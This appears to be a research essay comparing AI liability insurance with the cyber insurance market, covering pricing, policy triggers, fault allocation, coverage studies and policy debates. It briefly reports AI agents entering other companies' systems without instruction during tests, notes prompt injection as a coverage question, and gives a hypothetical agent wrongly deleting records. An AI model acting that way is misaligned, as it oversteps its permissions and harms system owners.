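A malicious event from October 2026 may eventually cost more. Two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) reports millions of attack attempts but few claims by early November. The insurer Coalition expects the claims to follow. According to the reinsurance broker Marsh Re, cited in *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers* (Cueto, 2026), the early losses came mainly from firms that shut down their own sites as a precaution. Whether a policy covers a voluntary shutdown depends on its wording.

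### Whether insurers have priced the worst case

Trout concludes that insurers are pricing catastrophic cyber risk "fairly well". The main evidence is that the US cyber loss ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, despite WannaCry and NotPetya, and that premiums stayed stable for the next two years. Trout adds that the CrowdStrike outage did not cause large price increases either.

The low 2017 loss ratio is weak evidence, because most of the NotPetya loss fell outside cyber policies. US-based insurers collected $1.89 billion in cyber premiums that year, so if those policies had covered the whole $3 billion loss, their loss ratio would have reached nearly 160% before any other claim. Most of the loss instead fell on property policies as silent cover, which property insurers had not priced at all. When the total stood at $2.7 billion, Verisk's loss-tracking unit attributed just over $300 million to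 cyber policies, according to Artemis.

Even within the cyber market, 2017 looks worse when insurers' loss ratios are averaged with equal weight for small and large companies. Eling and colleagues found that this average, for standalone cyber policies, rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in 2017, then fell to 33%. Their data do not show that NotPetya caused the rise, and a few small insurers with bad years could explain it. But individual insurers can be in serious trouble even when the ratio for the whole market is steady.

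The later outages are fairer tests because the losses did fall on cyber policies. They support a narrower claim, that insurers can absorb an event costing up to about a tenth of yearly premiums. They are very little evidence about whether insurers could absorb one costing two or ten times yearly premiums. Even 20 years without such a catastrophe would be weak evidence that insurers had estimated its likelihood correctly. If they put the chance at 1 in 200 each year but it was really 1 in 50, they would still have a 67% chance of getting through 20 years without one, compared with 90% if they were right.

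Ordinary loss ratios would not reveal the mistake either. To cover a catastrophe that costs 234% of premiums, a $20,000 policy should include $234 a year if the annual chance is 1 in 200, and $936 if it is 1 in 50. The $702 difference is 3.5% of the premium, which is easy to overlook in a market whose loss ratio has ranged from 32% to 67%. Until the catastrophe happens, an insurer that charges too little looks more profitable than it is.

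Policy terms also explain part of the good record, as Trout acknowledges. The $5.4 billion that CrowdStrike's failure cost the Fortune 500 equals 36% of worldwide cyber premiums, while the part Parametrix estimates was insured equals about 4–7%. Waiting periods, sublimits and deductibles account for some of the gap, and firms with too little insurance, or none, account for the rest. Nobody has published a breakdown that separates the effect of careful pricing from that of narrow cover.

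Insurers don't claim to have priced the most extreme losses. In September 2026 the research arm of the reinsurer Swiss Re said that "extreme cyber accumulation" exceeds what the private sector can cover (Hinton, 2026). A reinsurer has an interest in governments taking on the worst losses, but the exclusions in the policies its customers sell suggest that the claim is sincere. Trout's inference is reasonable for moderate shared losses but unproven for catastrophic ones.

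### Reliance on a few AI models

A single failure could also hit many of an AI insurer's policyholders at once, because most companies that use AI build on models from the same three providers. Trout and colleagues note two facts that reduce this risk: each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but only if somebody notices and switches.

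For now, insurers reduce their exposure with exclusions and with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses from failures of upstream models, including outages, defects and hallucinations. Taken literally, this would leave the shop from the earlier examples with very little coverage, because when its chatbot invents a refund, the cause is often a hallucination in the provider's model. The exclusion could remove the everyday claims the shop bought the policy for, along with the rare losses that hit many policyholders at once. The shop and its insurer would also argue over whether the model or the shop's settings caused the mistake, which Trout and colleagues say is often impossible to determine without good records.

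A sublimit for failures that hit many of a provider's customers would fit the problem better. With 1,000 policyholders and a sublimit of $20,000 each, the worst such failure would cost the insurer $20 million. Each policyholder would keep its full cover for mistakes that affect it alone.

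## Where AI losses differ from cyber losses

In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal made Air Canada honour a bereavement refund that its chatbot had invented. A cyber policy would probably have paid nothing, because such policies mainly cover attacks and outages, and the chatbot had suffered neither. In *Machine State of Mind*, a 2026 framework from the modelling firm CyberCube, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum stress that an AI system can do harm while working exactly as designed.

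A chatbot can also repeat a mistake to every customer who asks. The false answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars. If 1,000 passengers had relied on it, the airline would have owed $812,000. With a deductible of $10,000 per claim, an insurer would pay nothing if each passenger counted as a separate claim, and $802,000 if they all counted as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider defining in the policy when several losses count as a single event.

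### The kinds of harm

Most lawsuits that cyber policies pay for concern personal data. AI systems can harm people in many more ways, and a different policy may cover each kind of harm. The last column below largely follows how the Geneva Association (2025), the insurers' research group, assigns losses to policies. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers customers' losses from faulty technology, and media liability insurance covers what a firm publishes.

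| Harm | Case | Policy most likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| False promise | Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund | Professional liability or technology E&O |
| Faulty work | Deloitte Australia partly refunds a A$440,000 report with invented citations | Professional liability |
| Defamation | Wolf River Electric sues Google over a false AI summary | Media or general liability |
| Discrimination | A job applicant alleges age bias in a case against Workday, which sells hiring software | Employment practices liability |
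| Copyright | Anthropic settles with authors over pirated books for $1.5 billion | Intellectual property or media liability |
| Bodily injury | Families sue OpenAI over deaths | Product or general liability |

In late 2024, customers of Wolf River, a solar installer in Minnesota, began cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, former customers said they had learned through Google that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales, but the government had never sued it. One customer ended a $150,000 contract. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110–210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the company's libel suit against Google as considerably stronger than some earlier cases, because Wolf River does not seem to be a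 public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the suit back to Minnesota's state courts. No ruling on its merits had been reported by early December.

The suits over deaths could matter more to insurers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who argue that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. It was still undecided whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, analyse eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs.

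Some cases don't fit into one row of the table. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. If a small health-advice company had run that chatbot, it might have no cover even with two liability policies. Its general liability insurer could call the loss a professional mistake, and its professional liability insurer could point to an exclusion for bodily injury.

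### When a loss begins

A firm hit by ransomware usually knows within hours. Data thefts can go unnoticed for months, but investigators can often date the break-in from the firm's logs. Wolf River, by contrast, noticed only that customers were leaving. Some AI losses have no specific start date. In model drift, conditions gradually move away from the data a model was trained on, and its answers get worse without any single failure.

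Insurers need to date a loss to know which policy pays. Suppose a small online directory had published the false claim about Wolf River from October 2024, and Wolf River had sued it in March 2025. General liability policies usually cover harm that happens during the policy period, so the 2024 policy would pay for at least part of the loss. Professional and media policies often cover claims that arrive during the policy period, so the 2025 policy would pay. If the directory had accepted an AI exclusion when it renewed on 1 January 2025, whether it had any cover could depend on which kind of policy it held.

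Insurers can choose a clearer trigger. The Chinese insurer PICC is piloting a policy that requires someone to file a formal claim during the policy period. According to the Geneva Association, Munich Re's aiSure can pay for a firm's own financial losses when an AI model fails, without a lawsuit. This makes sense when both sides can measure the error rate, but it would not have helped with one false sentence about one solar company.

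### Who is at fault

After a cyberattack, the attacker is clearly at fault, even if the victim was careless. An AI failure can involve the company that trained the model, the one that built a product on it, the business that deployed the product and the person who relied on it. Courts have not settled how to divide the blame among them.

In Air Canada's case, the business that deployed the chatbot had to pay. Wolf River sued Google, which both built the AI system and published its answers. A court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI summaries and granted a temporary injunction, but Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* that the company will appeal. According to Security Management, the court also decided that such summaries have no free speech protection. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with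 a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had defamed him.

Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says the chatbot told him so. The judge declined to dismiss this theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Whether Google acted deliberately would matter a great deal to an insurer, because liability policies normally exclude deliberate harm.

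Even when a supplier is clearly to blame, the user's insurer may recover little. Suppose a defective model costs a shop's customers $90,000, and the shop's contract caps the supplier's liability at the $12,000 the shop paid in fees. The shop's insurer could recover at most $12,000 from the supplier. Some model providers promise to protect business customers against certain copyright claims, but they are unlikely to accept open-ended responsibility for everything customers build. Cyber insurers face similar contract limits when a software supplier fails, but they can pay an ordinary ransomware claim without first deciding which company was at fault.

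### How quickly the risk changes

AI systems often change while a policy is in force, as the shop's chatbot did, and a model can become unavailable. Laux and colleagues describe how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after release. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with new safeguards. An insurer that had tested a customer's Fable chatbot during those three days would have covered whatever model replaced it for the next few weeks.

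Improvements in AI don't necessarily lower the insurer's losses either. Trout and colleagues find that AI agents' capabilities are growing faster than their reliability. If an agent's error rate halves but its owner then trusts it with payments ten times as large, the expected loss rises fivefold.

### How far tests can measure it

Tests like those of the shop's chatbot could probably have caught Air Canada's false refund before launch.

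The Wolf River case was much harder to prevent this way. Suppose an AI search tool could describe 10 million businesses and made damaging false claims about 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000. A test of 100,000 randomly chosen names would find about ten of them, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But the test would have only a 1% chance of including Wolf River, and it would not show whether a victim would lose $150,000 or $24.7 million.

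A chatbot can harm someone's mental health over weeks of conversation, and a tester who asks thousands of single questions could easily miss that kind of failure. A suit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, concerns a teenage boy who died by suicide after extended interactions with a chatbot.

### What incident records leave out

Firms have reason to keep both AI failures and cyberattacks quiet, because records of them could help customers who sue. But people harmed by an AI system can often see the harm and go to the press, while victims of data theft may never know about it.

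The resulting public record is large but uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US financial regulator. It acknowledges that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost it nothing or had caused a loss it did not disclose.

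The study *Coverage Without Casualties?* compared insurers' AI products with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, which had no recorded incidents. Only three advertised cover for deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident. Insurers might be covering the wrong risks, but newspapers are also far more likely to report a faked video call than a sales forecast that slowly got worse, so the lack of recorded drift incidents doesn't show that drift causes no losses.

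### CyberCube's six families of AI loss

CyberCube first checked whether AI fits its existing description of a large cyber event, which has four parts: an attacker, the attacker's methods, a technology that many firms depend on, and the impact. AI fits well as a method of attack and fairly well as a shared dependency. It fits badly when it acts like an employee, because its mistakes then lead to the same claims as an employee's.

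Laux and colleagues therefore sorted AI losses into six "event families", using real cases to illustrate each.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Building or using the system breaks the law | Thomson Reuters sues Ross Intelligence over training data |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information | Microsoft's Bing confuses a man with a convicted terrorist |
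| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a bad decision | UnitedHealth faces a suit over an algorithm that allegedly led to wrongful refusals of care |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A jury finds Tesla 33% liable for a fatal Autopilot crash and awards $243 million |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or trick it | Deepfakes on a video call persuade an Arup employee to transfer $25.6 million |
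| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or its supplier fails or becomes unavailable | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 |

The first three families are mostly new to cyber insurers, and the last two extend cyber and crime losses. Physical perils include accidents and deliberate harm. A copyright lawsuit can put a small company out of business. Ross closed after it was sued, and a US appeals court ruled against it in September 2026, as The Rio Times reported.

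The framework has no probabilities or loss estimates yet. Its main practical tool is an empty grid that sets the six families against 11 kinds of policy, where each insurer marks whether its policies cover AI, exclude it or don't mention it. The boundaries between some families are also doubtful, so two insurers could fill in the grid differently for the same claim. CyberCube classes Air Canada's chatbot as an automated decision failure, but a passenger who relies on a false answer is a person acting on bad information, which is how CyberCube defines the family above.

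CyberCube seems right that no single policy can cover all these losses. Insurers' cyber teams currently answer most questions about AI, including those about other kinds of policy, and they may have little experience with employment or product liability claims.

### Mapping 55 threats to 26 insurance products

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled in a similar but much more detailed grid in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 threats, mostly from published catalogues of AI security risks, with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Three people independently coded each combination as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. When they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

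| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer named it in public materials such as product pages, so the 52.7% does not mean that insurance covers half of AI risk. They acknowledge that reading the contracts would produce far fewer affirmative codes. Their method also scores a broad description higher than a precise one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy gets 44 affirmative codes and Munich Re's aiSure gets 12, though aiSure has been on sale since 2018 and its terms may be clearer.

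The count also depends on how the coders read exclusions. They decided that ISO's generative AI exclusions clearly removed only three threats, compared with 39 for a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley. If ISO's wording also removed 39, and the additional 36 combinations had no position before, the affirmative share would fall to 49%. ISO's exclusions also count as one product out of 26, the same as a start-up's policy, even though any US insurer that uses ISO's forms can adopt them.

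The results are more useful for individual threats. Eight products advertise cover for hallucinations. None does so for "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools that their employer hasn't approved, and several exclude it. Leung and colleagues also pick out three problems that ordinary policies handle badly:

- An agent with all three of the abilities that the "rule of two" keeps apart is easy to exploit. Its owner should remove one of them before looking for insurance.
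- A company that knowingly exaggerates its use of AI to investors is committing an old kind of deception, which insurers have always excluded.
- Many firms rely on the same few models. Leung and colleagues consider this the only new insurability problem of the three.

### Berliner's criteria for an insurable risk

The Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine criteria for whether private insurers can sensibly cover a risk. Insurance researchers take these criteria from a 1982 book by Baruch Berliner. The right-hand column below applies them to the cyber market.

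| Criterion | Generative AI | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Hard to judge without systematic testing | Strained, because attackers choose targets and adapt |
| The largest possible loss is bearable | Badly strained | Badly strained by failures that hit many firms |
| The average loss is moderate | Badly strained | Mostly met |
| Losses are frequent enough to price | Too little data so far | Strained at first, better now |
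| The insurer knows enough about the buyer | Badly strained | Badly strained |
| The premium is adequate and affordable | Uncertain, especially for small firms | Met for most large firms |
| Limits are high enough | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Strained for the largest buyers |
| Cover fits public policy | Harmful uses are a problem | Ransom payments are a problem |
| The law permits cover and is clear | Laws are still changing | Mostly met |

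Cyber risk therefore strained two of the three criteria that generative AI strains most, and Reinsurance News also notes that the cyber market had similar problems with difficult checks and potentially large losses. Insurers learned to sell cyber cover anyway, with low limits and many exclusions. The Geneva Association adds that businesses that have suffered severe AI failures are keener on insurance, a warning sign of adverse selection. Older AI systems that only predict or classify meet the criteria much better because their tasks are narrower.

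The third criterion is the average loss, and there is only weak evidence that AI differs from cyber on it. The Geneva Association gives no average AI loss, only examples of what could go wrong. Lawsuits over deaths get more news coverage than small losses, such as a shop's $60 refund to a customer after a chatbot's mistake. The average across all AI losses could be lower than for cyber, even if the worst claims are larger.

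Leung and colleagues are much more optimistic about hallucinations, which they find meet all six of their criteria, based on Berliner's. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the Geneva Association judged generative AI as a whole, while Leung and colleagues judged one kind of failure and counted reliance on shared models separately. But part of their reasoning is that pricing must be feasible because several insurers offer the cover, and cyber insurers also offered cover in 2018, when many of their prices were too low.

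### Where AI and cyber losses overlap

Many losses that involve AI are still cyber losses, like a data theft that starts with an AI-written phishing email. Laux and colleagues describe a campaign in early 2026 that compromised more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker used AI to work at that scale but got in through weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. The victims would have needed the same controls and made the same claims if a person had done all the work.

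It is less clear whether cyber policies cover attacks on AI systems. In a prompt injection, the criminal sends the AI instructions but never logs in, so a policy that requires "unauthorized access" to a computer system might not cover the loss. Leung and colleagues say insurers could treat such losses as model failures and move them to AI policies. But they think most will more likely remain cyber claims, because cyber insurers have covered new kinds of attack before.

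A third group of losses involves an AI agent that enters someone else's systems without being told to. The best-known example is the OpenAI model that entered Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents, and CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026 that Meta and Google had confirmed others.

For the company that was broken into, this is an ordinary cyberattack, and its cyber insurer can treat it as one. The agent owner's claim is harder to settle because, as Laux and colleagues point out, cyber policies often distinguish malicious from accidental acts, and this break-in does not fit clearly into either category. The owner's insurer might argue that the agent broke in deliberately, and the owner would reply that no person intended it.

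### One set of deleted records under three policies

Suppose a software company stores orders for the furniture maker. It gives an AI agent permission to remove duplicates, but the agent deletes 6,000 genuine orders. The software company spends $50,000 recovering them. The furniture maker loses $150,000 of business in the meantime and demands that the software company compensate it. Under typical terms, the software company's three policies would respond quite differently.

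| Policy | Recovering the records ($50,000) | The customer's loss ($150,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Covered if the policy includes accidental failures | Probably not covered without an attack or data leak |
| Technology E&O | Not covered | Covered, unless the policy excludes AI |
| General liability | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The cyber policy's payout depends mostly on what caused the deletion. The agent had permission to delete orders, so there was no break-in. A policy that covers only attacks would pay nothing, but many also cover accidental failures and would pay the $50,000, less the deductible. If a criminal had tricked the agent into deleting the same orders, the software company would have a good argument that this was an attack, and the policy might cover the full $200,000.

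The furniture maker's claim fits most naturally under the technology E&O policy, because the software company's service failed and cost a customer money. But Leung and colleagues note that such policies often exclude or underinsure AI that a company built itself, and the Geneva Association finds that many insurers have started to exclude generative AI from cyber and E&O policies. If the policy has such an exclusion, the two sides might again argue over whether the AI or an employee caused the loss.

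The general liability policy probably pays nothing, because insurers generally don't count electronic records as tangible property. An AI exclusion wouldn't affect this claim. The exclusion could matter if the records belonged to a clinic and listed patients' allergies, because a patient might then be injured.

With a broad cyber policy and an E&O policy that doesn't exclude AI, the software company recovers $200,000 less its deductibles. With a narrow cyber policy and an AI exclusion, it recovers nothing. If the furniture maker had run the agent on its own records, it would have no claim from an outside customer to pass on, and any recovery would depend on its own cyber policy. Laux and colleagues warn that firms that harm only themselves with AI may have no cover.

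An underwriter can learn a lot about this risk before selling a policy. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes assessing agents by what data they can reach, whether they can change or delete it, how easily the firm can undo an action, and whether the firm can trace who did what. If the software company kept hourly backups and could restore the orders in an afternoon, the loss might be $7,000 instead of $200,000. Tested backups also help after ransomware, so cyber insurers' experience with them applies almost directly.

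### Easier or harder to insure than cyber

| Difference | AI is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can do harm without an attacker | Easier | Ordinary mistakes don't depend on what criminals decide to do |
| It causes more kinds of harm | Harder | One system can produce a small refund claim or a wrongful death suit |
| Several kinds of policy may respond | Harder | Buyers can fall between policies, and one insurer may pay under several |
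| Losses often have no clear start | Harder | The parties may dispute which year's policy pays |
| Several companies may share the fault | Harder | The law is unsettled, and suppliers limit what they will repay |
| The system itself changes quickly | Harder | The insurer may soon be covering a different model with new powers |
| Firms can test it before use | Easier | Tests can measure common mistakes, though not the rarest or the size of awards |
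| Incident records can reveal fault | Harder | Firms have a strong reason to keep them from claimants, and so from insurers |

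## What the cyber record is said to imply for AI

Writers who draw lessons from cyber insurance often disagree because they judge it by different results. Some ask whether the market is solvent, meaning that insurers earn enough to keep selling policies and paying claims. Others ask how much of their losses policyholders and victims recover. Still others ask whether insurance reduces harm.

Cyber insurers have stayed solvent, though no catastrophe has tested them. Their record on compensation is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach, compared with close to 70% in the data on small and medium-sized firms. The lower figure may be due to larger firms, whose losses can exceed their policy limits. Neither the surveys of buyers nor Ning's study can show whether insurance made firms safer.

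| Source | Main claim about AI | Result it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarcz and Wolff | Liability and insurance will do little for safety | Less harm |
| Trout | Insurance can reduce harm if policy shapes the market | Less harm |
| Trout and colleagues | Insurers can offer very large policies by 2030 if they cooperate | All three |
| Sharkey and Abraham | AI cover will grow as cyber cover did | Solvent market, compensation |
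| CSIS | Insurers need ways to check AI safeguards, and AI can't wait 20 years for cover | All three |

Sharkey and Abraham could therefore be right about the growth of AI insurance even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that it won't make AI safer. The sharpest disagreement is between Schwarcz and Wolff on one side and Trout on the other, because both sides are asking about harm.

### Whether prices will reward safer AI

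In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some AI developers liable for harm caused by their models. Supporters of such laws expect the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that developers would insure themselves against the lawsuits, so the incentive to be careful would depend on what insurers charge. They expect insurers to base premiums on a developer's size and sector, because data on AI failures is scarce and inspecting a system is expensive. A developer that spent more on safety would then pay the same premium as one of similar size in the same sector that didn't.

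*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers may find it easier to reduce liability than harm. They might bring in lawyers early, or require safeguards that look good in court but do little to prevent harm.

They are mostly right about cyber prices, since Ning found that security scores had little effect on what firms paid. The evidence does not fully support their further claim that cyber insurance did little to strengthen security.

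Cyber insurance is a weaker precedent for common AI mistakes than for rare ones. Testers can measure how often a shop's chatbot promises false refunds, but they can't easily measure how often a chatbot will contribute to a suicide. Schwarcz and Wolff partly agree. They think insurers may be able to model self-driving car crashes, which are visible and fairly frequent, and they note that some insurers have long sold narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance.

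Insurers' prices could settle much of this dispute. Under the earlier assumptions about claims, a shop whose chatbot makes false promises in 0.1% of conversations should pay $16,000 a year, and one with a rate of 0.4% should pay $64,000. Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction holds if two such shops of the same size pay nearly the same, and fails for this kind of risk if their premiums differ by roughly a factor of four.

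### Whether conditions can work without accurate prices

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that insurers can require safeguards even when they can't price them. Cyber insurers eventually agreed on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which Trout takes as a sign that lasting safeguards can be found for AI too. (Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit if insurers took on this role, but Trout did the research before joining and without its money.)

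An insurer needs less information to require a safeguard than to offer a discount for it. To set the right discount in the backup example, the insurer has to know how much backups cut the chance of a $500,000 loss. To justify requiring them, it only has to know that the cut is more than 0.6 percentage points, above which backups save more on average than the $3,000 they cost.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers know even this much about AI safeguards, and see little agreement beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming. But a 2025 IBM study they cite suggests that access controls help, and an insurer could easily ask for those. In the study, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. The 97% figure would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of unbreached companies that lacked access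 controls.

The cyber record partly supports each side. Insurers got firms to adopt controls, but firms often left gaps, and insurers could be strict mainly because cover was scarce. A staggered requirement for AI, such as a cap on unapproved refunds that starts with July renewals, would test Trout's argument. Smaller losses among firms that renewed in July than among those yet to renew would support it. Schwarcz and Wolff would have the stronger case if losses didn't change, or if insurers dropped the cap as soon as customers began to leave.

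### Whether crude prices restrain the scale of activity

Trout has another answer, which works even if insurers never learn who is careful. Economists distinguish between care, such as how cautiously someone drives, and activity, such as how many miles they drive. A premium that ignores care can still rise with activity. If AI companies deploy their products faster and more widely than is good for society, a premium that grows with deployment could slow them down.

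Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $100 billion. Doubling the number of users would double that chance and add $20 million a year to profits. The expected harm to others would rise by $100 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss would rise by only $1 million a year, and it would expand. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it couldn't pay the full damages.

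Now suppose the developer has to buy insurance. The insurer knows nothing about the developer's safety work, charges in proportion to the number of users, and aims for a loss ratio of 50%.

| Policy limit | Extra premium for doubling users | Is expansion still profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| $300 million | $600,000 | Yes |
| $10 billion | $20 million | No |

According to CSIS, specialist AI insurers offer at most $50 million of cover per customer, and OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. The argument from activity is sound in theory, but it holds for disasters only if coverage limits are many times larger than these.

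Cyber insurance also provides little evidence that higher premiums lead firms to scale back their activity. Trout points out that cyber loss ratios have stayed under control even though insurers rely on crude measures such as company size. This shows that insurers collected enough money, but it doesn't show that any firm did less because its premium rose. The filed price schedules suggest that the effect was weak, because a company could become far larger and pay only about twice as much.

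Revenue could be an even worse measure of activity for AI, because a developer may give its product away to millions of people. The proposal to base premiums on usage would address this. Trout's argument would be seriously weakened if companies with usage-based premiums kept expanding their riskiest uses as fast as companies with revenue-based premiums. If the first group clearly slowed that expansion, it would show that even an insurer with no view on safety can reduce risk.

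### The case for compulsory catastrophe cover

Trout's case for insurance is strongest for the companies that build the most advanced models, rather than for a shop that uses a chatbot. Trout finds much less room for insurers to improve matters with faulty products and small losses, because customers and lawsuits already push firms to be careful.

Developers of advanced models have several reasons to do too little about catastrophic risks, even when uninsured. They are racing for a huge market, and competitors share the benefits of their safety research. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each would rather leave prevention to the others. They also couldn't pay for the worst disasters, and young companies tend to underestimate rare ones. An insurer with its own money at stake would have more reason to worry about these risks.

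Trout doesn't expect an ordinary market to achieve this, and proposes a law requiring developers to carry insurance with high limits for specified catastrophes, ideally from a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to object to a reckless rival. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent.

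Cyber insurance offers little evidence about this plan, because cyber insurers developed in a voluntary market and mostly covered smaller losses. Trout relies more on the example of nuclear power. Early insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor years, which was roughly the right order of magnitude. A government report from the time estimated once in 20,000. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer backed it by giving discounts for good results. Serious incidents then fell sharply.

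Nuclear plants also had a strict public regulator, so insurers can't take all the credit. Nuclear technology also changes slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. A developers' mutual would have only a few members, and a single disaster could bankrupt it. Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for such risks, and relies instead on the insurer's motive to prevent them.

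The best evidence would be how a mutual treated its own members. If it made a leading developer delay a release even though the developer objected, Trout's confidence would look justified. If it approved every release and set premiums by members' size alone, it would have repeated the pattern that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

### Whether cooperation would have improved the cyber market

The 2026 blueprint for AI insurance gives a more hopeful explanation of the problems in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers kept their claims data to themselves, struggled to agree on minimum controls, and used wording that made policies hard to compare. They think this contributed to narrow cover, low limits and volatile prices. The blueprint has 37 authors, but only Trout endorses all its claims.

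In their view, common minimum requirements could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware. That assumes insurers would have chosen the right controls. A common standard based on insurers' early forms would have helped victims restore their files but might well have left out the login controls that insurers later demanded.

Cooperation also couldn't have removed the danger that one failure hits thousands of policyholders, which is another reason for low limits.

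The blueprint gives two reasons why sharing data should be easier for AI than for cyber. The first is that AI data goes out of date within months, so an insurer gains less by hoarding it. But this also makes the data less useful to share. The second is that a chatbot's rate of false answers doesn't help hackers, unlike a description of a firm's defences. It may still help a customer who is suing, however.

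Pooling claims has reduced harm elsewhere. In the Closed Claims Project, anaesthetists and their insurers studied confidential malpractice claims to develop safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major cause. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because lessons about one AI model may not stay useful for even a year, while those about anaesthesia can for decades.

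The blueprint forecasts that a large company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate. That condition would prove wrong if insurers offered that much cover without sharing their data. If they pool data and agree on minimum controls but limits stay in the tens of millions, the more likely obstacle is fear of losses that hit many policyholders at once.

### Whether AI cover will arrive in time

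Sharkey and Abraham think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Older liability policies already cover many AI losses without naming them, and policies that do name AI are beginning to appear, much as cyber policies did. They want courts to treat each kind of AI liability separately, so that problems with insuring one kind don't affect decisions about another. The market seems to be developing this way. Leung and colleagues found that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, with some covering model drift and others covering false answers or deepfakes.

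Cyber insurance became a large business, but slowly. Sharkey and Abraham give a figure of $16.6 billion for the US market, though this must be the world total. The market was worth about $350 million eight years after the first policy, and still less than $1.5 billion after 16 years. If AI cover grew at the same pace from 2025, when several specialist insurers started selling it, it would reach those levels in about 2033 and 2041.

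CSIS considers that far too slow. More than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests. A Geneva Association table, adapted from a broker's work, covers 14 AI risks under eight standard kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But an insurer with permission to use an exclusion might not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

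The filings show that cyber policies had a stable form by 2007, when insurers were still borrowing prices from other lines or guessing. That conflicts with a common explanation that cyber was delayed because insurers had to wait for data. CSIS says that the policies arrived only once actuaries could support them, and Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) likewise links the growth of cover to a growing record of incidents. Missing data may keep AI policies small and expensive, but it needn't prevent them, which supports Sharkey and Abraham's case.

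CSIS also argues that many businesses are effectively barred from activities they can't insure. Cyber is a poor example of this, since nearly all small companies use computers but few have a cyber policy. AI exclusions in general liability policies could matter more, because customers often require suppliers to have general liability insurance. Even so, companies' spending on advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, when little dedicated AI cover existed.

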